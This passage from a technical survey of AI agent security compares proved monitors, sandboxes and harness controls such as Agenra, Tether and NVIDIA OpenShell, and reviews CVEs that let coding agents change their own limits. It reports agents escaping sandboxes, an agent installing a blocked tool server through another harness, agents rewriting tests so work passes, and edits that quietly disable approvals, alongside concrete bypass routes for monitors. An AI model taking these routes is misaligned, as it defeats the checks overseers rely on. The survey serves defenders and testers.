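Lean proofs establish this for three kinds of edit: raising a quota, adding a permission at the end of a list, and swapping neighbouring permissions that can never match the same effect. The proof for a raised quota compares the old and new lists step by step. Whenever the old list can use a permission, the new list can use the same one or an earlier one. If it uses an earlier one, the old list had already exhausted that permission, so the new list still has at least as much quota left for every permission and never runs out first.

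For other edits with finite quotas, Python code generates a candidate relation between the old and new counters, and Lean checks that every possible charge preserves it. This check keeps the Python code outside the trusted computing base.

The inclusion guarantees only that old work still succeeds. Raising the send quota in the report task from one to two preserves every old sequence but also lets the agent send the report twice. If users relied on the single send, that edit is a TCB regression, and a certificate of preservation does not reveal it. Agenra has a separate search that tries every sequence up to a chosen length in a model of the tools and looks for a forbidden one. With the quota at two, it found the second send.

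### The evaluation

The developers wrote 51 policy edits and used an independent program to work out which of them preserved existing work. Agenra certified all 21 that did and none of the 30 that did not. The following selection, from a smaller set with six required workflows, shows how preservation and safety come apart:

| Edit | Each single request still allowed | Required workflows kept | Admits a forbidden sequence |
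|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the permission for B to cover A or B | Yes | 4 of 6 | Yes |
| Add a second permission for A | Yes | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| Remove the permission for A | No | 1 of 6 | No |
| Raise the quota for B | Yes | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| Reverse two unrelated permissions | Yes | 6 of 6 | No |

Another edit came from a real product, the open-source app builder Dyad, which had raised its agent's free message quota from five to ten. Agenra certified the change. But Dyad returns quota when a message fails and Agenra does not, so the certificate covers only successful messages within one quota period. It is unknown how often Agenra can handle real policy edits.

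Checking an edit took about a tenth of a second. Searching for forbidden sequences takes much longer. In the report task, which has six tools, searching sequences of up to six events took 0.8 seconds, while searching those of up to eight took more than two and a half minutes and over 12 million steps.

The trials with live agents are weaker evidence for Agenra. Without a guard, the model Qwen sent the raw report in 15 of 20 attacked runs, and the model Hermes in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both figures to zero, but so did a simple guard the developers wrote by hand. The attacks also disrupted the legitimate work. Qwen completed 5 of 20 attacked tasks and Hermes 10 of 20, with or without a guard. In trials with three configurations of Anthropic's Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard. A short handwritten check did as well as Agenra on known attacks, so the case for a proved core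 rests on untested sequences and later edits.

### What stays trusted after the proof

*Agenra* does not claim to verify the complete system. The parts around the core remain in the trusted computing base:

| Part | What a fault there could do |
|---|---|
| Policy translation | Drop a rule, so that the core correctly enforces the wrong policy |
| Handle mapping | Make the core check the shortened report while the mail tool sends the original |
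| Message transport | Corrupt a call or a decision on its way between Python and Lean |
| Dispatch | Run a call that the core refused, or a different call from the one it checked |
| Lean compiler and runtime | Produce a program that behaves differently from the proved source code |
| Scanners and tools such as Sanitize | Label secret content as public |
| Tool declarations | Leave out an effect, so that no rule covers it |
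| Lookup rules and the directory | Put the wrong address in the slot |

Dispatch can fail when an agent framework delivers the refusal as a program error, logs the error, and runs the forbidden call anyway. It is just as easy to declare a tool incorrectly. In one test, the developers registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it performed, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion.

The boundary around the Python code is also weak because it relies on the identity of objects within one Python process, which does not stop other code in that process from bypassing the core. An agent that can only propose tool calls cannot exploit this, but if an agent can run its own Python, the developer would have to run that code outside the process.

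#### A correct monitor with a wrong address

The directory is the clearest example of what the proof does not cover. Suppose an attacker has replaced the address in Alice's entry with their own. The agent performs the permitted lookup, and the core stores the attacker's address in the slot because it came from the right field of the right tool. The agent then proposes to send the shortened report to that address. The core allows the call, and the report goes to the attacker, because the label is public, Sanitize produced the body, the recipient matches the slot and a send remains.

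Every theorem still holds. The theorem about slots guarantees that the address came from a successful designated lookup, and it did. The core would detect a problem only if it had already received the correct address in the same task, because the conflict between the two results would disable the slot. To protect against this, a developer needs a second source for the address or a person who recognizes it.

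A missing rule has the same effect as a wrong fact. The first version of the report policy had no rule about which tool produced the message body. When the developers replayed calls captured from the agent trials, that version admitted five messages whose body did not come from Sanitize. The handwritten guard refused all five, and the core did too after the developers added the missing rule. However, an agent could still pass the attacker's text through Sanitize and send the result until another rule restricted what Sanitize may receive.

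### Three other tool boundaries

Other designs place a monitor at the same point, and their trusted parts differ mainly in which facts the monitor has to be given.

#### APPA: tool contracts and transformations

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps a label on the agent's session. The label records who may see the data the agent has read so far and how much to trust that data, and it can only become stricter as the agent reads more. The system's trusted computing base contains the monitor, the tool contracts, the authorities that may approve an exception and the registered data transformations.

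A tool contract declares what kind of data a tool will bring in, what it changes and what must be true before it runs. One tool in the tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A monitor that checked only what the agent had already read would allow the call. APPA also counts the data that the contract declares the tool will bring in, so it can block the call before the tool reads anything. But if the contract omits the ledger, APPA allows the call. It still checks the tool's actual result before the agent sees it, but by then the email has been sent.

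If a tool has no declared label, APPA can use a cast, a trusted transformation that assigns one when a later check needs it. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a cast never loosens the session's existing label. They also prove that a check that passes with casts would have passed with complete labels, provided every cast returns a label at least as strict as the correct one. If a cast labels a payroll file as public, this condition fails and the second result is no longer guaranteed.

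An authority can be a person, a set of fixed rules or another language model. Each has a declared limit on what it may approve, so a language model acting as an authority is part of the trusted computing base for everything within that limit. In 1,320 guarded test runs, no attack succeeded, and utility ranged from 64.2% to 91%.

#### The out-of-band proxy: identity and connectors

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy between the agent and business systems such as the issue tracker Jira. The proxy can refuse a call, narrow a query before it reaches the system, and remove records or fields from the reply. The data owner writes a policy in the authorization language Cedar that limits what any agent may do. A second policy can only tighten those limits for a particular agent.

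The proxy has to know which agent is calling, so the platform attaches an identity to each call, outside the arguments that the agent controls. If this identity binding failed, an agent could bypass its own narrower policy and do anything the owner's policy allows, but it still could not exceed the owner's policy.

The connector is the code that translates a call into terms the policy can use, such as "update this issue", and does the same for the records and fields in the reply. A policy can't protect a field the connector leaves out. Calls that need approval wait on a channel the agent can't read or forge, so that channel is also a trusted part.

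Millstone and colleagues prove on paper that the order of the rules does not matter and that an agent's policy never permits more than the owner's. Both results depend on five obligations that the surrounding code must meet. The team tested the system with 71 tasks on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, using four models and 3,621 runs. A run failed if protected data reached the agent, a protected value appeared in its answer or a forbidden change took effect. With six data-handling rules in the prompt, 57.6% of runs failed, compared with 0.2% when the proxy was added. When each scenario is weighted equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). The share of runs in which the agent did what the user asked fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because some tasks asked for things that the policy forbids.

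A proof obligation also failed during the experiment. The proxy narrows a query by combining the agent's filter with the policy's, and the theorems hold only if the backend applies both. In 116 runs, the simulated backend could not handle the combined query and fell back to another one, which broadened the filter in 65 of those runs. The policy engine had decided correctly, and the error came afterward. Excluding all 116 runs barely changes the result (40.5 points), but the defect shows that an obligation can fail even in a test system built by the proxy's developers.

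#### ARM: refusals as information

Millstone and colleagues make the proxy return an opaque failure when it refuses a call, with no policy name or reason. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, explains why this matters. If an agent under an attacker's influence tries to read a protected file, the wording of the monitor's refusal can show that the file exists. The agent can then reveal this in an email that contains no data from the file, so a monitor that tracks only returned data does not detect the leak.

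Chinaei's monitor, ARM, runs in a separate process from the model and keeps a graph of calls, results and refusals. After refusing a call, it links that call to the next one and refuses that too, because the refusal may have influenced it. As published, this crude rule appears to block every call after the first refusal, because each refused call is linked to the next.

Chinaei tested ARM on three attack scenarios, each designed so that the outcome depends on one feature of the graph. ARM blocked all three, and a version without the graph blocked none. These tests show that the mechanism works as intended but don't measure how often it would help or interfere.

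Chinaei puts ARM at about 910 lines of Python, although the module sizes in the paper add up to about 1,260. Either way, the code is short enough to review closely, but neither count includes the Python interpreter or the graph library. ARM also relies on whoever assigns trust levels to each tool's output and on whatever reports which earlier results went into a call.

ARM adds an output for testers to examine. A release that changes "request refused" to "request refused: salary record" may block the same calls as before but disclose more information.

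### Tether: working out what a command does

Agenra and these three designs all need someone to declare what each tool does. Such declarations do not work for a terminal, where a command can run any script. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) lets the command run first, then works out its meaning from what it did.

Like KAIROS, Tether holds file changes in a temporary layer and network requests in a proxy. While a command runs, Tether records its system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open, read or write files or use the network. Tether translates these calls into a short sequence drawn from 11 abstract actions, such as "copy this file to that one" or "upload this file to that host". A policy engine written in Lean checks the sequence, and Tether releases the held changes and requests only if the engine allows every action.

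In the paper's example, the agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a sensitive inventory over the report and then runs exactly the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second because the copy gave the report the inventory's sensitive label.

Unlike Agenra's general theorems, the proofs about Tether also cover a particular policy. Sistla and colleagues wrote a policy of 24 rules and proved in Lean that seven properties of it hold for any starting state and any number of actions. One is that secret data never reaches a host outside the machine. A language model helped write the proofs, but this adds nothing to the trusted computing base, because Lean's proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

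#### What the inference adds to the base

The theorems apply to the abstract actions, so they protect a user only if those actions accurately describe what the command did. Tether's trusted computing base therefore includes the operating system kernel, the system-call tracer, the temporary file layer, the network proxy and the translation itself. It also includes Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime.

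System calls do not reveal how a program uses the data it reads, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them. This errs on the safe side but causes false alarms. For example, a search across the whole disk opens secret files, and Tether treats their contents as read. The translation also ignores some routine reads, such as files every program opens at startup, and a mistake in the list of ignored reads could hide a real flow.

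Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating random chains of file operations. For each chain, they computed the correct abstract actions directly, then ran the same operations using randomly chosen shell commands and system calls. Any difference in the decision or the final labels would reveal an error. They also instructed an agent to get past the monitor. The attacks initially succeeded 40% of the time, partly because Tether did not track hard links, which are additional names for the same file. After repairs, the rate fell to zero by the third version. The failure to track hard links did not contradict any theorem, because the theorems do not cover system calls.

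On two benchmarks of coding and system administration tasks, Tether blocked all 344 recorded attacks in scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 benign runs (4.7%). A reimplementation of Claude Code's auto mode blocked 91.6% of the same attacks and 9.7% of the benign runs. The comparison favours Tether in two ways. The test set contains only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action, which leaves out background processes and databases. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy on benchmark runs, so new tasks might produce more false alarms. By their count, 28.2% of the runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other need someone to judge the content, which no rule about data flow can do. For example, someone may have to recognize a malicious change to a file that the agent is allowed to edit.

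### What a proof removes, and which changes void it

A proved core stays in the trusted computing base, because a fault in it could still send mail to the wrong person. But for the properties the proof covers, the developer relies on the theorem's wording, Lean's proof checker and the compiler instead of on having read or tested the core's source code well enough. A proof removes from the base only the parts whose output Lean checks, such as the Python code that proposes Agenra's certificates and the model that wrote Tether's proofs.

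Later changes seldom make a theorem false. More often the theorem stays true but no longer describes the system that is running:

| Change | Effect on the guarantee | A check that could reveal the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the Lean core | Lean rejects any proof that no longer works | Rebuild all the proofs |
| Someone edits the policy | General theorems survive, but proofs about the old policy do not carry over | Prove the properties again, or search for forbidden sequences |
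| A tool gains an effect | The tool's declaration is no longer complete | Compare the tool's real effects with its declaration |
| The runtime starts to handle calls in parallel | The assumption of one call at a time fails | Propose two sends at once with a quota of one |
| A new framework handles refusals differently | A refused call may still run | Check that the tool receives nothing after a refusal |
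| A faster tracer replaces the old one | The abstract actions may no longer match the commands | Repeat the random file-operation tests |
| A developer rewrites the core in a faster language | The proof no longer covers the code that runs | Compare both versions on the same inputs |
| A new Lean compiler builds the core | The source is still proved, but the program may differ | Run the old test calls on the new program |

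Some of these changes are likely. Sistla and colleagues already suggest writing a version of the policy engine in a language such as Rust and building a faster tracer, because the current tracer slowed their experiments.

Lean checks the proofs again after an edit to the core, but a developer can make a failing proof pass by weakening the theorem or assuming the difficult step. Agenra's build checks reject unfinished proofs and new assumptions of this kind, but they can't detect when a weaker theorem no longer covers what users rely on. A change to a theorem's wording therefore needs the same review as a change to the policy.

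## NVIDIA OpenShell: keeping enforcement outside the agent's reach

A proof about a monitor protects users only while the monitor stays in place, and an agent that can write files and run programs may be able to change the monitor. OpenShell, an open-source runtime from NVIDIA, addresses this by starting the enforcement code before the agent and running the whole harness within limits that the agent cannot lift. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* explains the reasoning behind the design. In that post, NVIDIA is arguing for its own product and gives no measurements of it.

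NVIDIA separates behavioural controls from infrastructure controls. Behavioural controls, such as prompts, model safeguards and harness logic, influence what an agent tries to do. Infrastructure controls, such as file permissions and network rules, limit what it can do. NVIDIA recommends both but relies only on infrastructure controls for firm limits, and it concedes that the policy they enforce can be wrong.

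### From launch to the first request

NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes agents working in isolated environments called sandboxes. A supervisor runs inside each sandbox. A gateway service outside the sandboxes stores policies, settings and credential records, and controls who may change them.

Suppose a company lets a coding agent read an issue tracker but not write to it. The agent starts in this order:

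1. The gateway has a container system or a virtual machine runtime create the sandbox.
2. The supervisor starts, connects to the gateway, authenticates itself and fetches the policy.
3. The supervisor applies the file restrictions and starts the harness as a child process with reduced privileges.
4. The harness starts its tools and plugins. They run under the same limits, as does any script the model writes.

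When the agent requests an issue, the sandbox's network setup forces the request through the supervisor's proxy. The proxy checks the destination and which program is making the request. If the operator has configured it to inspect the traffic, it can also allow reads and block writes on the same service.

The agent holds a placeholder, never the tracker's real password. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor substitutes the real password after the network and credential checks succeed. KAIROS, by contrast, left real credentials inside the virtual machine. With placeholders, an agent that leaks everything it holds does not leak a usable password, but it can still misuse the account through requests the policy permits.

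According to NVIDIA's product page, enforcement is "outside the agent workload", but according to the architecture documentation, the supervisor runs inside each sandbox workload. Both can be true if the supervisor is in the same sandbox as the agent but outside the agent's own processes, in which case the operating system kernel has to keep the supervisor and the agent apart. KAIROS's monitor is more separate from the agent because it runs on the host, outside the virtual machine. OpenShell can also use a virtual machine, which protects the host better, but by this description the supervisor inside it still shares a kernel with the agent.

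OpenShell's trusted computing base therefore includes the kernel, the supervisor with its proxy and policy engine, the gateway and its database, and the software that creates the sandbox.

### Settings that weaken or widen the boundary

The supervisor fixes the file and process limits when the sandbox starts, and an operator has to recreate the sandbox to change them. Network rules, credentials and the routing of model traffic can change while the agent runs. Live changes are convenient when an agent needs another service, but they mean a test at startup does not cover the whole run.

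NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* and *Support Matrix* list several settings that affect what the policy achieves. The tests in the last column follow from the documented behaviour.

| Setting or event | Documented behaviour | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Request rules in "audit" mode, the default | The proxy logs a forbidden request and still forwards it | Send a forbidden write to a test server and check that nothing arrives |
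| No protocol set for a destination | The proxy checks the destination and the calling program, but not each request | Repeat the forbidden write on every permitted service |
| File restrictions in best-effort mode | The limits depend on what the host's kernel supports | Try to open a forbidden file on every kernel version in use |
| An operator approves a new destination | The permission lasts until someone recreates the sandbox | Check after the task whether the agent can still reach it |
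| The supervisor cannot refresh its settings | It keeps the last working configuration | Withdraw a permission during an outage and check how long it remains usable |

Defaults can change between releases, so a tester needs the effective configuration of the deployed version. Audit mode helps identify which requests a task needs, but if a company forgets to switch to "enforce", its written rule provides no protection. For file restrictions, OpenShell also has a strict mode that fails closed by refusing to create a sandbox if the kernel lacks the required support.

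Keeping old settings during an outage is harder to judge. The agent can keep working, with only permissions that the operator approved at some point. But the operator may have since withdrawn some of them, so the supervisor does not fail closed for withdrawals. NVIDIA's principle is that a missing or stale control should trigger a switch to a safer state approved in advance. An old policy meets that standard only if the operator would still accept everything in it.

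The agent can also ask for more access. Red Hat, which offers OpenShell as a developer preview in its AI platform, describes a "policy advisor" that tells the agent which rule is missing after a refusal. The agent can propose that rule, and a developer outside the sandbox accepts or rejects it. In an automatic mode, a formal prover (a program that checks logically what a policy would permit) replaces the developer for low-risk changes. It checks whether the new rule would:

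- reach sensitive internal addresses;
- open a connection that the proxy can't inspect to a service for which the agent has credentials;
- let a program use credentials at a new destination;
- add a new type of request to a service that already accepts the agent's credentials.

None of these checks determines whether a new destination is allowed to receive the project's data. NVIDIA warns that data could leave through any permitted destination. Red Hat also requires that the prover raise no "security notes", which may cover this case. Before turning on automatic approval, an operator should test it with a proposal for an unfamiliar site that needs no credentials.

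The agent's explanation for a proposal does not count as evidence, so the model stays outside the trusted computing base. In automatic mode, the trusted computing base includes the prover and its list of checks. NVIDIA applies a similar rule to anomaly scores and other signs of risk, which may reduce an agent's access but never increase it. Under that rule, KAIROS's language model oracle and Claude Code's classifier could block an action but not release one.

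### Narrower limits for subagents

A harness may divide a task among subagents, each with its own session. In NVIDIA's design, each subagent gets a child runtime that caps its access. The program that coordinates the agents also runs under its own policy. If the coordinator could create children with more access than it had, it could get around its limits by delegating to them.

Comparing the two lists of permissions is not enough to prevent this. ZeroClaw Labs, which develops another agent runtime, has code that refuses to create a subagent whose permissions exceed its parent's. The same code makes parent and child share their budgets for actions and cost. Otherwise a parent with a budget of *B* actions could start *n* children, each with a fresh budget, and the group could take (*n* + 1)*B* actions. If *u*ᵢ is the number of actions taken by agent *i*, with the parent as agent 0, the code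 has to maintain

*u*₀ + *u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ ≤ *B*.

A suitable test uses up the whole budget in the parent, then starts a child that attempts one more action. A release that gave each child its own counter would pass a comparison of permission lists but fail this test.

### Testing the case for isolation

The case for OpenShell combines several claims about why a harness should not enforce its own limits. They support different conclusions.

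Text that a model reads can steer it, so a firm rule should not depend on the model's judgement. The attacks on unguarded agents in the Agenra and KAIROS tests support this, but it doesn't require moving the check out of the harness. Injected text can't change the answer of Agenra's Lean core, even though that core works at the tool boundary. NVIDIA's claim that every harness-level control still depends on the model's behaviour is too broad, because a harness function that compares each command with a fixed list gives the same answer whatever the model has read. The function's weakness is its coverage, since the model can affect which commands reach it.

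Whether the agent can edit the check matters more. The invoice assistant, for example, could edit a policy file kept in its own folder. NVIDIA cites DeepSeek Harness, whose core behaviours developers can replace with plugins, and argues that a layer built to be modified can't reliably prevent its own modification.

This is the strongest part of NVIDIA's case, but it applies only to what the agent can write, and developers can have a harness that is easy to modify without giving the agent write access. A company could install the same harness under a separate user account, make its files read-only to the agent and load its plugins once at startup. The operating system would then protect the harness's checks. A tester should use the agent's identity to try to change the code, plugins and settings, both directly and through any tool that writes files for the agent.

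OpenShell starts before the agent because an agent can skip a control that it has to call. Suppose a harness offers a safe deletion tool alongside an ordinary command line. The agent can still delete files through the command line, however well the safe tool works. Anderson's requirement that a monitor always be invoked rules out this arrangement. An external runtime can have the same problem if the harness starts outside it and sends it only the commands that seem dangerous. A check inside the harness, meanwhile, can be unavoidable for every call that passes through the harness. Every route to an effect must pass through the check, and moving the check to another process does not ensure this by itself.

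Harness controls also rely on assumptions about what models will do, and those assumptions can stop being true. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) describes an agent running in Pi, a small open-source harness. Gore asked it to install a malicious tool server of a type that Pi did not support. The agent found a copy of Claude Code on the same computer and installed the server there. Pi's lack of support would have prevented the installation if the agent had not looked for another route.

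Relying on a sandbox also means assuming that the agent cannot find an exploitable fault in the kernel, the proxy or any service it can reach. Several laboratories reported in 2026 that agents had escaped environments meant to contain them. The assumption becomes less certain as models improve, so installing a stronger model is a good reason to test the boundary again.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the changes OpenAI made. The company began moving untrusted code into more isolated sandboxes and added network controls so that one compromised component would not be enough to reach the internet. It is also investing in using its models to test these boundaries continuously. It now requires monitoring of the models' written reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts,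 staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also changing how it trains the models, for example by rewarding them for stopping safely when a task is impossible.

### Who may change the next release

The protections described so far apply while an agent runs. Run-time isolation keeps the enforcement layer in a separate process with its own identity, file permissions and credentials. Build-time isolation restricts who may change the enforcement code, its tests and its releases. If a company has only run-time isolation, its production agent may be unable to tamper with the supervisor, but a coding agent elsewhere in the company could still edit the supervisor's source code, and the next update would install the change.

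Coding agents now do a large share of such work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This figure is self-reported and does not show how much of that code enforces security. Still, a developer can no longer assume that a person wrote the checks that enforce an agent's limits.

The coding agent can weaken those checks without being hostile. Suppose a developer asks it to repair a failing build, where a test fails because the path resolver now accepts a link that leads out of the permitted folder. The agent could make the build pass by fixing the resolver or by changing the test to expect the new behaviour. If one agent can edit both the code and the test and then approve its own work, a passing build is weak evidence that the protection still exists.

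A company can separate these powers much as it separates a tool call from permission to run it. The coding agent may propose a change to the enforcement code, but another identity has to approve it. A reviewer examines changes to the security tests separately from changes to the code they test. The release system checks the new code with a copy of the old tests that the agent cannot edit. The signing key stays outside every environment where an agent runs.

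Vendors already provide some of the later protections. Red Hat supplies signed images of several coding harnesses, so customers can check where an image came from. NVIDIA says that NemoClaw, its package for installing agents with OpenShell, accepts only specific reviewed versions of OpenShell's programs and supervisor image. This prevents someone from substituting a different program after the review but doesn't help if the reviewer missed a weakened check.

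### Small changes that add up

A reviewer can also approve several reasonable changes that together remove a protection. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, call this "progressive envelope degradation", where the envelope is the harness. In their example, an agent that can edit its own harness changes a test so that incomplete work passes, then gives a new tool write permission, and finally turns off the approval for that tool.

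Let *D*₀ be the original deployment, and *D*₁, *D*₂ and *D*₃ the deployments after each change. Consider the property "the agent can't write incomplete work without a person's approval":

| Deployment | Change | Incomplete work passes | New tool can write | Approval required | Property holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D*₀ | None | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| *D*₁ | Looser test | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
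| *D*₂ | Write permission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *D*₃ | Approval turned off | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The property fails only at the last step, but the earlier changes made that failure possible. A reviewer who compares each deployment only with the previous one sees a single approval disappear at *D*₃. Comparing *D*₃ with *D*₀ makes the loss much easier to see. Developers should therefore test every change against a fixed baseline of security properties, for instance by replaying recorded actions. Someone should separately review any proposed change to the baseline itself.

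For harnesses that can change during a run, Gertler and colleagues propose keeping five records:

- what shipped in the release;
- which parts may change;
- the configuration at the start of the run;
- each important change, with the old and new values, who requested it and who authorized it;
- the configuration and outcome at the end.

The change log should be append-only and stored where the agent can't write. But protected storage doesn't ensure that the log is complete, because an agent able to turn off an approval might also keep that change out of the log. Gertler and colleagues therefore want a trusted component to record changes where they take effect, and an independent observer to compare the log with the configuration in force. Both belong to the trusted computing base for any claim that relies on the log.

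They also want separate entries for sandboxing and permissions, because the two can fail independently, much as confinement and authorization can in KAIROS. For example, an approval rule inside the harness cannot contain a process that has escaped its sandbox. A product description that mentions only a "security layer" doesn't show which of these protections the product has.

The proposal is a framework with no experimental results. In an example entry based on Claude Code's documentation, Gertler and colleagues found that the product did not itself produce the three records needed for each run. A tester could reconstruct part of the history from session logs, permission events and file changes, but could not always tell who had authorized a change.

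### What controls inside the harness do better

A harness has the user's request, the name of the tool and the meaning of each argument, which OpenShell's proxy often lacks. For the invoice assistant, the harness can compare the attachment with the invoice the employee requested, while a proxy may receive only an encoded file going to a permitted mail server. OpenShell can recover some of this information by interpreting web requests, but each additional format needs more trusted code, and the user's request does not appear in the traffic.

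Harness controls are also easier to give to many developers at once. Gore tested this with SHarD, a version of Pi that installs its controls with a single command. The study had four phases:

1. Test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in their permissive configurations.
2. Add security controls to both and test them again.
3. Test Pi without added controls.
4. Test SHarD, which combines Pi with the controls that had worked well enough in the second phase.

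The controls were a sandbox called nono, rules that blocked deletion commands, a content filter and a scanner for skills (packages of instructions an agent can install). SHarD left out the content filter. The suite had 23 tests, each scored 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure and 0.5 for a mixed result, such as an attack that failed but whose text still reached the model.

| Category | Tests | Claude Code, before and after | Codex, before and after | Pi and SHarD |
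|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content protection | 9 | 66.7% → 66.7% | 61.1% → 61.1% | 37.5% → 44.4% |
| Skill scanning | 6 | 58.3% → 100% | 16.7% → 75.0% | 58.3% → 100% |
| Tool restriction | 2 | 50.0% → 100% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 50.0% → 100% |
| Sandbox | 6 | 58.3% → 100% | 50.0% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 100% |
| All tests | 23 | 60.9% → 87.0% | 45.7% → 69.6% | 52.3% → 78.3% |

SHarD scored 100% on the three categories whose controls it included, the same as Claude Code with controls. Codex scored 75%. The content filter had responded in only one of its nine tests and had mistaken the skill scanner for an attack. The small improvement in SHarD's content score came partly from one run in which the agent noticed the scanner among its skills and became more cautious, but it did not do so again in similar tests.

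These results show that a team can distribute working controls with a harness, but Gore designed the tests to check whether each control worked at all, not how well it resisted attack. The tool category has only two tests, and one of them checks that a permitted write succeeds, so the category's 100% score rests on one blocked deletion. None of the 23 tests involves asking the agent to change its own rules. Gore reports no regression because no category's score fell from Pi to SHarD, but an unchanged average could hide the loss of a particular protection.

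The study also supports part of NVIDIA's case. Gore concedes that SHarD's deletion rules are not a firm boundary and that an agent can get around them by using a route other than the command tool. The nono sandbox is firmer because the operating system kernel enforces its limits and every child process inherits them. SHarD distributes the sandbox through the harness, but the harness does not enforce it.

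SHarD's startup order still differs from OpenShell's. SHarD starts first, checks whether it is in the sandbox, and restarts itself inside if it is not. If the extension that runs this check fails to load, nothing in the described design forces the restart. A release test should remove the extension and confirm that the harness refuses to run. The installer also needs protection because it is part of the trusted computing base, for the same reason as the invoice assistant's updater.

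The best evidence that a harness can reduce harm comes from OpenAI. After its containment failure, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during security tasks. ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt could reduce the rate of compromise by more than 100-fold. OpenAI had not used those protections in the evaluations where the failure occurred.

Gertler and colleagues point out that the result comes from the developer and concerns one evaluation. It is not a general measure of safety. It also combines the harness with the system prompt, so it does not show how much either contributed. And a lower rate does not limit what the agent can do. For example, suppose the chance of a serious action falls from 1% to 0.01% per run. Over 10,000 independent runs, the expected number of such actions falls from 100 to 1, but the chance of at least one is still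 about 63%.

A company should keep controls that reduce harm this much, even if it can't count on them to stop every attempt. But it also needs to test the isolation layer with those controls turned off. Otherwise, a well-behaved agent may never attempt the forbidden action, and a broken boundary will pass the test.

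## Published defects that let agents change their own limits

Several coding agents have shipped with defects in the kind of boundary that OpenShell is meant to secure. Some defects let the agent change its own limits, and others let the limits change without anyone's approval. Most of what is known comes from security advisories, in which a vendor describes a defect and names the version that fixes it, and from CVE records, which are numbered entries in a public catalogue of reported defects.

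These records are good evidence that a particular protection failed in particular versions, and they help a tester decide what to check. They don't show how common such faults are, because they omit defects that nobody has found or reported. They also don't show which product is safest. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists 12 CVE records from 2026 for that product, which may mean that it has many faults, that many researchers have examined it, or that Docker publishes defects that other vendors fix without announcing. Severity scores don't help much either, because the same defect can score differently under different versions of the standard scoring system. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25725* gives one defect in Claude Code a score of 10.0 out of 10 under version 3.1 and 7.7 under version 4.0.

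### Codex CLI: a boundary taken from the model

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, runs commands in a sandbox that limits where they can write. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-59532*, versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could set the writable area from a working directory that the model generated, even if that directory was outside the folder where the user started the session.

It is reasonable to let a model choose the working directory, the folder where a command runs, but the same value should not also have set the boundary for file writes. This put the model in the trusted computing base for the file-writing rule, even though the operating system enforced the boundary it received. The sandbox still blocked network access, but file writes were limited only by the Codex process's own permissions.

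OpenAI fixed the defect in version 0.39.0, which converts the path to a standard form and checks that the boundary comes from the folder where the user started the session. A company that also uses the Codex extension for code editors has to test it separately, because the extension needed its own update, to version 0.4.12, according to CIRCL's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025).

Let *s* be the folder where the user started the session, *m* the working directory supplied by the model, and *W*(*s*, *m*) the set of files that the sandbox lets a command write. The repaired property is that the model's choice makes no difference:

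*W*(*s*, *m*) = *W*(*s*, *m′*) for all *m* and *m′*.

To test it, a developer can start a session in a test folder and attempt the same writes from several working directories, some inside the folder and some outside. The working directory should not change which writes succeed. One of the directories should be a link that leads out of the folder, because OSV's *CVE-2025-55345* (2025) describes an earlier defect in which Codex followed such links. A test suite that only used working directories inside the folder could have passed on the faulty versions.

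### GitHub Copilot and Claude Code: settings the agent could write

A settings file belongs to the trusted computing base if the enforcement layer applies the settings in it, as with the invoice assistant's policy file. Coding agents often keep such files in the project folder, where the agent needs write access to do its work.

Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* describes such a defect in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Copilot could change project files without the user's approval, including `.vscode/settings.json`, which holds settings for the editor that Copilot runs in. This violated the requirement that an agent must not be able to change the settings of the program that controls it.

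Microsoft disclosed much less in its entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*. The entry classifies the defect as command injection, in which a program treats data as part of a command, and does not mention a settings file. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected from version 17.14.0 up to, but not including, 17.14.12. The `.vscode` folder belongs to Visual Studio Code, a separate product, so that editor's users can't tell from this range which version they need. Neither record describes what Microsoft changed.

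Because there is so little information about the repair, a tester has to rely on behaviour. The tester has the agent try to change the settings file in a disposable project, then restarts the editor and compares the effective configuration with the one before the attempt.

Claude Code had a similar defect. On Linux, its sandbox uses bubblewrap to control which files a process can write. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), versions before 2.1.2 protected `settings.local.json` but left `settings.json` unprotected if that file did not exist when the sandbox started. Code inside the sandbox could create the file to control what Claude Code ran outside the sandbox after a restart.

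Anthropic fixed the defect in version 2.1.2, but the record has no details of the fix. A regression test should start the sandbox once with each protected file present and once with it missing, and try to create, edit and replace the file from inside. It should then restart Claude Code and check whether the effective configuration has changed. Without the restart, the only visible effect would be a new file in a folder where the agent is allowed to create files.

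#### NVIDIA's rule on configuration files

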